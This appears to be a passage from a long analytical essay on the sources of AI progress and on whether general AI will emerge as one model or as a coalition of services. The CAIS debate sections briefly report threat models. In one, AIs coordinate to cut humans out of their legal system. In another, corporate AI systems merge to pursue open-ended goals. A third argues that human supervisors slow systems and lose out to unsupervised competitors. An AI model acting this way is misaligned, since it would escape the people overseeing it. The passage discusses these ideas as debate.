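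The point about cost has not held up, since those companies kept paying. But Brooks was right that a single network still has many sources, which matters for the argument about research programmes. A language model has no separate parser that an engineer could remove, but different research programmes produced its ingredients, including its architecture, its training method, its data and the chips it runs on. Researchers can leave out one ingredient, retrain the network and measure how much worse it performs.

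### Where the ingredients came from

Manufacturers designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw video games, and their engineers competed for years over frame rates. Drawing a game means doing the same simple arithmetic for many pixels at once. Training a neural network also consists largely of simple arithmetic repeated across big arrays of numbers, so GPUs suited it very well. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped set off the deep-learning boom, trained on two gaming cards.

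The transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, came from machine translation. Earlier translation networks processed a sentence one word at a time, keeping a running memory of it. Researchers then added attention, a mechanism that weighs how relevant every other word is to the current one. *adaptNMT* (2024), a paper about translation software, describes the natural next step as seeing whether attention could handle most of the translation by itself.

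*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) showed that the transformer, a network that uses attention instead of recurrence, could outperform earlier translation systems. On English-to-German translation, it beat the best earlier results, including those of ensembles that pool the output of several models, by more than 2 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On English-to-French, it set a single-model record after three and a half days of training on eight GPUs. The transformer could also make far better use of such chips because it processes the words of a sentence in parallel during training.

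Vaswani and colleagues offered English parsing, one of the jobs that pipelines had given to a separate program, as evidence that the design worked beyond translation. In hindsight, this hinted at what was coming, but they claimed nothing about general intelligence in their abstract, and a reader in 2017 could reasonably have seen the paper as being only about translation.

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train software agents towards goals that people can recognise but struggle to write down as a formula. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A network learned to predict their choices, and the agent then practised until the network rated its behaviour highly. Labelling 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Developers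 later used the same method to turn text predictors into assistants that follow instructions.

This ingredient fits poorly with the claim that necessary components come from people with other goals. The researchers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, which both openly aimed at AGI. A follow-up paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), presents the approach as a way to align agents with what people want. The researchers had advanced AI in mind, but they were trying to align it rather than make it more capable. A rule against research that increases AI's abilities might well have exempted them.

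No research programme produced the training text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that OpenWebText, a typical public collection in 2019, consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The people who wrote those pages or upvoted them were not building AI.

Three of the four ingredients came from people who weren't pursuing AGI, but this is less striking given that hardly anyone was pursuing it at the time. If 99 per cent of relevant work has other aims, most of the work that later proves decisive will too, even if AGI researchers are far more productive per person. The pattern might not continue now that several of the world's richest companies are explicitly trying to build AGI.

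### Attempts to measure what mattered

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate better methods from bigger budgets. They gathered published results from 2012 to 2023 and used about 231 models for which they knew the size, the amount of training data, the date and the test score. They then fitted the equation

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

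where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the network and *D* is the amount of training text. To allow for better methods, they let both quantities grow exponentially with the date, so a 2022 model counted as if it were larger than a 2016 model of the same size.

On this estimate, the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP) needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient. Over the same period, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. In a Shapley-value analysis, scale accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance, and methods accounted for the rest. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7, with a range of 3 to 46.

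These figures are now mainly of historical interest. New methods and larger budgets tended to arrive together, which makes it hard to separate their effects, and the fit can't be used to estimate the effect of most individual inventions. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho concedes that the model assumed every laboratory had equally good software at any given date. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that true growth could be up to nine times slower.

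In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and removed improvements that the field had adopted since 2017, such as newer ways to encode word order or to keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. They also trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before the transformer. The final runs took three days on eight GPUs, about the same time and number of GPUs that the transformer's inventors had used for one translation system.

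Most individual changes cut compute by less than a factor of two. At small scale, the changes from an LSTM to a modern transformer together cut it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying their separately measured gains would predict 21.7. The improvements overlapped, much as Watson's answer-type scorers did.

The comparison between architectures gave the more important result. On this text, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that no model could get its loss below 1.9. For the loss above that floor, with *C* standing for training compute, they found

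transformer: 86.2 × *C*^−0.093  LSTM: 39.7 × *C*^−0.067

The small difference between the exponents compounds as compute grows. Setting the two expressions equal shows that the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer grows as *C* to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39, where *C* is now the transformer's compute budget. The transformer's advantage, the ratio of the two budgets, therefore grows roughly as *C*^0.39. A tenfold increase in the transformer's budget multiplies this advantage by about 2.4, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by about 200. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

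Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly the compute of notable models in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 |
| All other improvements they counted | 2.6 |

The factors multiply, so comparing them fairly means comparing their logarithms. By that measure, the change of architecture accounts for 72 per cent of the total. The transformer looks several times better in a small experiment but hundreds of times better at the scale where developers used it.

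The total is very uncertain. Making the gap between the exponents up to a quarter smaller or larger, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, changes the total to between 485 and 35,860. Nobody had tuned LSTMs at large scale, and a better training recipe might narrow the gap.

### How a small test can miss a pivotal programme

If the two fitted curves are extended to smaller amounts of compute, they cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would perform better than the transformer. This is only an extrapolation, but Ho and colleagues also cite work in which older architectures were more efficient than the transformer at small scales. A laboratory that screened ideas on tiny models could have rejected the transformer on good evidence.

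Even when a new method performs better, its lead may be too small to notice. Researchers have usually spent years tuning the established method, while the new one is still a rough first version, and this difference in tuning can hide a modest real advantage.

Careful researchers made this kind of mistake when working out how to balance model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published rules for dividing a compute budget that put most of any increase into a larger model. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that data should grow just as fast as the model. Later work traced the error partly to the small models used in the original tests. The two sets of rules give similar results within the range Kaplan and colleagues tested, but diverge as budgets grow.

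Some methods barely work on models below a certain size. Reasoning training, for example, has a model attempt problems many times and rewards the attempts that reach a correct answer. Suppose a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries. The chance of at least one success in 64 tries is about 0.6 per cent, so there is almost nothing to reward. A larger model that solved it one time in ten would almost certainly succeed at least once in 64 tries. Epoch AI suggests that both reasoning training and preference learning would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, even though the ideas could have been, or were, developed at small scale.

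Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Alex Paino, who worked on the initial training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. A funder or regulator who ranked research programmes by their results on small models would therefore overrate some and underrate others, and would discover these mistakes only by paying for large runs.

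### Criticism and newer experiments

The main weakness in the work of Gundlach and colleagues is that its conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation across five orders of magnitude heroic, and points out that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. The review quotes a total gain of over 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP, while the paper now gives 3,360 for a smaller compute budget. The larger budget explains only part of the difference. The rest comes from a revision to the paper, which shows that the data constrain the estimate only loosely.

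Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the paper by Gundlach and colleagues understates the effect. Gundlach and colleagues credit the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of a network's many sub-networks, with a constant twofold gain. One other study puts the gain at about 7-fold at 10²² FLOP, and another puts it at about 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. These two estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

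A more serious challenge is that much of the progress may not have come from algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the gains that compute doesn't explain. Patel and Han tested this by training models from seven yearly recipes on seven yearly collections of text, from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

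Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding the effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. In terms of compute, though, the gains clearly overlap. Multiplying them gives a factor of 44, while the reported yearly rate for both together, 1.57, compounds to only about 15 over six years. Patel and Han are also cautious about applying the results to large models. Small networks have little capacity to waste on bad text, so clean data may help them more. Much of the work on architecture also went into making huge training runs possible, which a small test can't measure.

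None of the newer studies repeats the architecture comparison at a much larger scale, which would settle the most, but their results strengthen Brooks's side of the argument. If careful selection of text helped more than several years of work on network design, people were still supplying a good deal of knowledge, but earlier in the process.

### What an outsider could have tracked

Picking the decisive programme in advance would have been very hard. Someone who fully accepted Sutton's essay in March 2019 would have known to bet on learning and computation, but the essay doesn't mention the transformer or suggest scaling text prediction.

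Tracking spending on compute would have worked much better. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Training at that scale requires chips, buildings and electricity, all of which leave traces. If new methods produce their largest gains only in large runs, an observer who tracks those runs also detects much of the effect of methods unknown outside the laboratory. Compute is the scarce, shared resource that a rule could target without naming the right line of research.

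Forethought goes further and argues that growing compute makes such methods easy to find. If nobody had invented the transformer in 2017, a clumsy version in 2026 might still have been a hundred times more efficient than an LSTM, and somebody would have noticed. On the 352-fold estimate, with budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, LSTM developers would have reached the compute they needed about four years later. The delay would probably have been longer, because LSTMs make poor use of parallel chips and investors might not have kept paying for such slow progress. Still, the estimate suggests that the transformer was pivotal for reaching a given ability by a given date, but perhaps not for reaching it eventually.

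Training compute is still an imperfect measure of capability. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and credits better data. A small model can also learn from a large one's output. DistilBERT, which learned from an earlier Google language model called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. Estimating DistilBERT's abilities from its own training compute alone would give a figure that is far too low.

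Rates of progress in methods also depend on the baseline. In the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of growing mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who quotes such a rate therefore has to state the baseline.

Scale may also stop being such a good guide. Ilya Sutskever, who co-authored the AlexNet paper and much of OpenAI's early work, divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and a new age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He runs a company that is betting on this view, so he is not neutral. If he is right, the next decisive idea may be as hard to spot as the transformer was, although testing it would probably still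 take a lot of compute.

### A single product with several models inside

GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, again combined several models in one product. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. The router bases its choice on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on usage data, including when people switched models by hand, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented GPT-5 as a solution to the confusing list of models that users had faced before.

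By the definitions used so far, this was one company's modular system. The router was a very limited orchestrator, since it picked one model for the whole job instead of dividing the job up. On any single question, such a system can do no better than the best model available to it. Across a mixed set of questions, it can beat each of its models only if different models are best at different questions. If the reasoning model is at least as good as the others at everything, the router only saves time and money.

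In the system card, OpenAI says it plans to integrate these abilities into a single model "in the near future". Erman and colleagues had described the same path, from modules to one system, for speech recognition.

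## Will general AI arrive as one system or many?

IBM's engineers built Watson out of many parts, and language models later took over most of the jobs those parts did. General AI could follow either pattern, combining many parts or relying on one model to do their jobs. Several of the people who have debated this longest took their positions before language models took over those jobs, and some of their arguments have held up better than others.

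### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler made the fullest case for many systems in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report that Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2. He was answering people who pictured advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals in the world.

He started instead from the service, a limited task, such as translating a letter, that a system performs with limited time and resources. He expected developers to automate one task after another until AI services could do almost everything people might want done, at a superintelligent level. He called the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

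His argument begins with AI research. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks of AI research, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and searching for better architectures. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none needs a system that can do everything. AI could therefore speed up AI research, and each improvement could speed up the next, without any system rewriting itself.

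Some of the services would develop new ones. When someone asked for a task that no existing system could do, these services would work out what the person meant, suggest a design, build and test it, and monitor it in use. Drexler concluded that a collection of services that can extend itself on request already amounts to general intelligence. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), his slides for a workshop that month, he remarked that comprehensiveness plays the role in CAIS that generality plays in AGI.

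A service can have a narrow task and still draw on extensive knowledge. A superb translation service would benefit from knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but would use it only to translate. Drexler's model therefore allows very knowledgeable systems, as long as their tasks are limited.

With thousands of services, something has to match each request to the right one. Drexler suggested representing tasks and services as lists of numbers, or vectors, so that similar ones lie close together. A request with vector **r** would go to the service *i* whose vector **s***ᵢ* minimizes the distance ‖**r** − **s***ᵢ*‖. He pictured the services as tiles covering a space of tasks, with larger tiles for broader services. A request that fell outside all the small tiles would go to a development service, which would take longer and need a fuller description of the job. Companies already use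 this kind of matching to find products in very large databases.

Drexler also appealed to the division of labour among people. A chemical company employs some people who know organic chemistry and others who know finance. They can train in parallel because neither subject depends much on the other. He found the same pattern in a mixture-of-experts translation network, where thousands of sub-networks came to specialise in different features of language during training, although nobody had assigned them specialties.

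That example supports only part of his case. It suggests that complex work encourages specialisation, but the specialists were all parts of one network that one team trained as a whole.

Drexler allowed for a single company supplying every service, because he thought automated research was compatible with strong centralisation. He also expected that someone would eventually use the services to build an AGI agent, unless others prevented it. He forecast that very broad services would come first, which could happen with or without a coalition.

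### Objections to the services model

AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times before publishing his doubts in a blog post, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For example, a network might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough for most cases, without understanding law the way lawyers do.

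Ngo argued that powerful AI services would be hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones would be hard to combine into a system that could compete with a unified agent.

Some tasks are also difficult to divide. Ngo's example was the post he was writing, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that changed as he wrote. He could not see how to split that work between a service that understood ideas and one that wrote essays. He accepted modules, but thought it would be uncompetitive to require that people specify, or at least understand, each module's job, because networks that learned their own internal structure were already doing better than hand-made designs. Without that requirement, he pointed out, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service.

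Ngo added that people use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do. A lawyer and an engineer both read, remember, plan and argue. If many services need these faculties, building them once is probably more efficient than building them for each service. A system that has these faculties and learns new jobs quickly is an AGI.

Later developments have supported Ngo on this point. Drexler wrote in 2019 that networks for recognising faces, classifying images and translating text were all distinct, and that it was hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. A single language model now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. Drexler has since accepted that language models weaken his argument considerably, though in his view not decisively, and that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought.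 He also observes that developers still adapt general models to particular jobs. That is a reasonable defence of services, but it leaves far fewer separate systems, since a dozen services may now be one model with a dozen sets of instructions.

Ngo's other main worry was the system that combines the services. Ngo argued that it would need a broad understanding of the world, and enough time to carry out long plans, to combine the right services for an unfamiliar job. It might then be the kind of agent that Drexler hoped to do without.

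Drexler's report contains a partial answer, which is that coordination needs knowledge of its own. The manager of a chemical company can leave most of the chemistry to chemists, but still has to notice when a chemist is wrong or know which other chemist to ask. Ngo guessed that Drexler would split the overseer into limited services too, and replied that the dispute would then be about whether such a divided system could compete. If the overseer has to be nearly general, most of the system's generality is in one component, and "coalition" is a misleading name.

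Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares tools that only give people information with agents that act on it. One of its arguments is that waiting for humans limits a system's speed, the same bottleneck that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe in AI research. If a human supervisor causes half of a trading program's delay, speeding up the program can at most double its overall speed, and competitors without supervisors will beat it.

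Gwern's second argument is that the freedom to act makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. It can also decline to act and do what a tool would do, so the best agent should always match or beat the best tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful.

Neither argument shows that one system will beat many. Drexler counted agents with limited jobs among his services, and a thousand agents from a thousand companies would have all the advantages that Gwern describes. Gwern's reasoning also implies that a general model with access to outside specialists should do at least as well as it would alone, if it learns when to ignore them. The strongest system of any period will therefore probably be able to call on other systems, though how much they add remains uncertain.

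Gwern's arguments are stronger against Drexler's forecast that people would have little reason to build open-ended agents. An investor who wants more money, and does not care how it is made, has no specific service to request. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that AI laboratories are trying to build agents because their users want them.

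### Can separately built systems share what they learn?

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disagreed about whether one AI project might suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, which they called a "foom". The answer depended largely on how easily AI systems could share what they learned. If one project's discoveries are useful to the others, progress spreads and the first general AI will probably draw on many developers' work. Otherwise, a project with a small lead may be able to extend it alone.

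Yudkowsky thought that AI systems with different designs would struggle to use one another's knowledge. Hanson agreed that sharing knowledge would be hard, but he thought it would also be valuable, so he expected the groups of AIs that managed it to beat those that did not.

Hanson also expected AIs to buy and sell "mind parts", and thought they might reveal their inner workings to prove that they were honest or committed to a plan. Yudkowsky, in *True Sources of Disagreement*, objected that Hanson's analysis treated AIs as black boxes, much like people except cheaper and more numerous. His own case depended on what would happen once someone redesigned their inner workings. Hanson replied that redesign was just an improvement in the parts being traded, and that they really disagreed about how easy the parts were to improve and how much the improvements would add.

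Present-day AI supports some of what Yudkowsky and Hanson each expected. The numbers inside one trained network are generally meaningless in a network with a different structure, so developers cannot transfer a skill by copying them across, which supports Yudkowsky. But language models can exchange requests and results in ordinary English, whoever built them, and this is an easy form of the sharing Hanson had in mind.

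Developers can also train one model on another's output, as with DistilBERT. This kind of sharing may make coalitions less likely, because developers have much less reason to keep a specialist model once a general model has learned the specialist's skill from examples of its work.

Yudkowsky also suggested that general AI mostly fails to work until all its parts are in place, then improves dramatically, much as humans became far more capable than chimpanzees despite having a similar brain design. He was thinking of a single AI, but a coalition could go through the same change if an outside developer supplied the last missing part. He did not think a distributed takeoff would be safe either, because he feared that AIs in many places would easily coordinate to cut humans out of their legal system.

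Hanson later compared his position with Drexler's in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He noted that both had argued against "lumpiness", but Drexler meant lumpy tasks and Hanson meant lumpy innovation. Tasks are lumpy if one system has to do them whole, and innovation is lumpy if progress comes in a few large steps. Either can occur without the other. A language model that improves through hundreds of small changes combines lumpy tasks with smooth innovation, while a network of specialized systems that one invention suddenly makes far more capable would be the reverse.

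### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues take seriously the possibility that general AI will arrive as many systems, and they cite Drexler as a forerunner. They write that AGI in a network nobody designed as a whole would be less an entity than a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents in which people mainly direct and check the work. They expect this economy to grow out of agents' uneven skills, the cost of the best models and shared standards for communication.

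Uneven skills give agents a reason to work together. A model may reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make a basic mistake on an easy one, which another model may be able to solve. Developers can make skills more uneven when they build a harness, the software around a model, for one field. A harness for legal research might impose a sequence of steps that suits lawyers but hinders other users.

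Some of the evidence for this premise is out of date. Tomašev and colleagues cite work from 2024 to support the statement that no single model had come close to covering the full range of human abilities. They also put most models' time horizon on software tasks below three hours, meaning that the models usually failed at jobs that would take a person longer than that. By May 2026, METR, the organisation behind the measure, had listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model that can complete longer jobs has less need to divide them up, although it may still lack a skill that another system has.

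The economic argument is that frontier models, the most capable ones available, cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose that a frontier model costs *F* per job and always succeeds. A specialist costs *s* and succeeds with probability *p*, and it costs another *c* to find the specialist, hand over the work and check the result. If the customer falls back on the frontier model whenever the specialist fails, the average cost is

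*s* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*F*,

which is less than *F* when *s* + *c* < *pF*. Say the frontier model costs $1, the specialist and the coordination cost 5 cents each, and the specialist succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The average cost is then 30 cents, a large saving. If the frontier model's price drops to 10 cents and nothing else changes, trying the specialist first costs 12 cents on average, and it is cheaper to skip it. (The prices are invented.) Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialised models may remain slightly cheaper even then. But a slightly lower price is not enough if coordination costs more than the difference.

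This argument also does not fully support its conclusion, because low prices may explain why a large network of specialists would exist but not why it would become general before any single model did. In the example, the frontier model could have done every job by itself, so the network saved money without gaining any ability. To become general first, the network would need some members that can do things the frontier model cannot, however much anyone spends on running it. Cost may still matter indirectly, because a busy market encourages developers to build unusual specialists and connect them.

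Tomašev and colleagues expect the network's growth to depend on how easily businesses can put agents to work. Early adopters of electricity and computers had to spend heavily on reorganisation, which lowered their measured productivity for a while before it rose. The network will stay sparse if agents are similarly hard to deploy, but if standards remove most of the difficulty, it could grow faster than anyone can put safeguards in place.

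### From shared protocols to a sudden jump

Two standards are meant to make these connections easier. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, gives tools and data sources a common way to describe what they offer and receive requests from a model. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets agents advertise their skills and pass tasks to one another. A shared standard can reduce the work of connecting 20 agents to 50 tools from as many as 1,000 separate connectors, one per pair, to 70 adapters, one for each agent and tool.

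The earlier financial report example shows what the standards can and cannot do. Suppose four different companies made the four agents: A orchestrates, B searches, C parses documents, and D runs code. A finds B in a directory and asks it for filings and market news. A then forwards the filings to C, and passes C's figures and B's news to D.

A shared protocol can handle the directory and deliver messages, but it cannot ensure that the agents interpret those messages correctly. If C reports income in thousands of dollars and D reads the figures as dollars, D will understate the company's income by a factor of a thousand, even though every message arrived in the correct format.

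Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the spread of standards such as MCP may increase general ability as much as improvements in the agents themselves. That may be right, but it doesn't favour coalitions over a single system, because MCP is just as useful to a developer who wants to give one powerful model a calculator and a database.

The same example shows how a new orchestrator could cause a sudden jump in capability. B, C and D might be on the market for a year while every available orchestrator sends filings to the wrong agent or fails to request the units. If a better orchestrator then divides the job correctly, the network can write financial reports even though B, C and D have not changed.

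The effect grows with the number of steps. Suppose a job has *k* steps, and the orchestrator gives each step to a suitable agent with the right instructions with probability *q*. Suppose also that the agent then succeeds with probability *a*. If every step has to succeed and failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability (*qa*)^*k*. The table shows illustrative values for a ten-step job.

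| Agents' success rate per step (*a*) | Whole job, weak orchestrator (*q* = 0.80) | Whole job, strong orchestrator (*q* = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% | 74% |
| 0.80 | 1% | 9% |

If the agents are good, better orchestration turns a network that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. A network of mediocre agents still performs poorly, because an orchestrator can only draw on skills that the members already have. The calculation exaggerates how abrupt the change would be in a system that checks its work and retries failed steps. Hearsay-II's improved scheduler produced a smaller gain of this kind in practice.

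Tomašev and colleagues say the change could also happen gradually as the network accumulates skills. If it is sudden, people or an automated process might introduce the new orchestrator.

### A race between integration and general models

A general model may improve faster than engineers can connect specialist systems to it. Suppose a specialist is eight months ahead of the best general model at some skill. If integrating it takes six months, the coalition has an advantage for only two months before the general model catches up. If a shared protocol cuts the integration time to a week, the advantage lasts for most of the eight months. Engineers spent years combining Watson's parts, and that pace would be far too slow against a rival improving as fast as recent language models have.

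Supporters of the patchwork hypothesis can answer that each new general model may join the coalition as a better orchestrator. Many specialists are also adapted general models, so they may soon improve when the general model does. This keeps the coalition competitive, but more and more of its ability comes from a single source.

Specialist systems are likely to last longest where their advantage comes from data or equipment rather than skill. A hospital may have records that no other developer can train on, and a laboratory may have instruments that a language model cannot replace by improving. If the first general AI depends on outside components, systems built around such resources are more likely to be among them than specialists in writing or programming.

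Given these arguments, the most plausible outcome is something between one system and many, in which one very capable general model coordinates specialists from other developers. Researchers would have to run experiments without the specialists to find out whether they mattered much.

### Coalitions that hire people

A network of AI agents might hire people for the skills it lacks. Tomašev and colleagues concede that including people arguably makes the idea trivial, because a group with human members can easily have general ability. They would still count such a group as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense" if it hires people only for narrow, specialised tasks or physical work, and if the AI agents set the objectives and do the coordinating.

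These conditions depend more on who is in charge than on how much the AI can do. An AI manager that hires a lawyer, an accountant and an engineer, gives each a narrow assignment and combines their answers would seem to qualify, although people did nearly all the difficult thinking. A group with a human director and AI staff who do all the legal, financial and engineering work would fail because a person sets its objectives, even though its AI members are far more capable than the AI manager.

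A better test of ability would be to remove the people and see which cognitive tasks the system could no longer do. Losing the doctor who interprets a blood test would reveal a gap in the system's reasoning, but losing the courier who carries the sample would not, even though the courier may be essential to the diagnosis. If the definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, needing a courier makes no difference. Tomašev and colleagues' definition includes any task that people routinely perform, so on a literal reading a system that has to hire couriers falls short.

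Human members may also be useful only for a time. Gwern describes this happening in "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used programs to catch blunders. Later, players left most moves to the programs and helped by choosing among the suggestions of several programs. From around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

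Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so people may stay useful for longer in other kinds of work. Drexler thought senior decision-makers would keep control of strategy, because speed matters less there and people can judge the advice they receive. Ngo answered that a chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's strategy has no reason to stay. The company's AI systems might then merge into one that pursues an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

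### Coalitions without an orchestrator

A patchwork AGI might also arise without a central coordinator. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could borrow skills directly from one another or buy them in a market, if they could find out which agents offered which skills.

Suppose a customer asks D, the agent that can run code, for a financial report on a company. D has no figures, so it buys them from C. C needs the filings and pays B to find them. D then calculates the trends and pays another agent to write the summary. Each agent deals only with its own suppliers and customers, and none has a plan for the whole job.

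The directory, prices and contracts now coordinate the agents, as the orchestrator did, and they can be just as pivotal. If the only directory shuts down, the agents keep their skills but cannot find one another. Losing one of several competing directories may make little difference.

Such a network would be awkward to test because its membership can change with every job. Writing a financial report may involve entirely different agents from diagnosing a patient, or even from writing the next report. A tester could still send requests to the network and record which ones succeeded, but the results would describe the network only as it was at that moment.

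A network with no central planner may also have no single goal. Drexler argued that a system made entirely of rational agents need not behave like one agent with one goal, because its members can compete with and criticise one another. A market of this kind might therefore have general ability without being an agent.

Agents in such a market would also struggle to trust one another. D has to decide whether C's figures are right, but it bought them because it could not produce them itself. Inspecting an AI's inner workings, which Hanson suggests AIs might allow, would help, but researchers still understand only a fraction of what happens inside large networks. For now, an agent would have to rely on reputations, trial jobs and second opinions, each of which adds to the work of coordination.

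## Composite systems tested against single models

A general model may eventually learn to do everything that specialists from other developers can do, or a group that includes those specialists may stay ahead. The clearest comparisons so far used ARC-AGI-2, a test of learning new visual rules. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one task, the shapes look like spaceships with coloured particles inside, and the rule is to take the particles out and use them to extend the nose.

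The solver gets two guesses. ARC Prize, which runs the test, does not publish the tasks it uses for official scoring. According to The Decoder, at least two of about 400 people solved each task, so humans as a group officially score 100 per cent, but the average test-taker scored only 60 per cent.

### Outsiders take the lead on ARC-AGI-2

In November 2025, the start-up Poetiq announced that it had beaten Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize later confirmed that Poetiq scored 54 per cent at $30.57 per task, compared with 45 per cent at $77.16 for Deep Think, as TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports.

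Poetiq used Google's existing Gemini 3 Pro instead of training a new model. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3* describes a controller that gets an answer from an existing model, criticises it, requests improvements and checks the result. Grid puzzles suit this method because a proposed rule that fails to reproduce the example pairs must be wrong. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call this kind of procedure a refinement loop and describe it as the defining theme of the year. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1 per cent by itself, according to the news article *Gemini Takes the Lead*, so Poetiq's software added about 23 percentage points.

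In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), Johan Land, an independent researcher working alone, combined models from three companies. His system produces up to 29 candidate answers per task: 21 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

The candidates also differ in how the model receives the task. Eight work from the grids as text, ten from a picture, and eleven involve writing a program that turns the input grid into the output. Land deliberately draws the pictures slightly distorted. Perfect ones worked less well, possibly because the models then read them cell by cell instead of looking for shapes.

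Three more runs of GPT-5.2, which Land calls judges, then read all the candidates' reasoning in one long prompt. Each judge gives two points to its first-choice answer and one to its second. The two grids with the most points become the final guesses. If the first eight candidates largely agree, the system skips the rest to save money.

Many candidates tend to make the same mistake on hard tasks, so a majority vote, though simpler than using judges, can select a wrong answer. In one task, 12 candidates produced the same wrong grid, eight produced a different wrong grid, and only one was right. All the candidates had found the main rule, a pattern that acts like a stamp, but they differed over what happens at the edge of the grid, which the examples left unclear. The judges used their two guesses to cover both possibilities, and one was correct.

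ARC Prize announced the official result on 3 February 2026. Land's system scored 72.9 per cent, the highest on the leaderboard.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Poetiq with Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | 45.1% | $77.16 |
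| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |

Land treats the 54.0 per cent entry as a standalone model in his text, although his leaderboard table credits it to Poetiq. The mistake makes little difference to his claim, because GPT-5.2 Pro scored almost the same.

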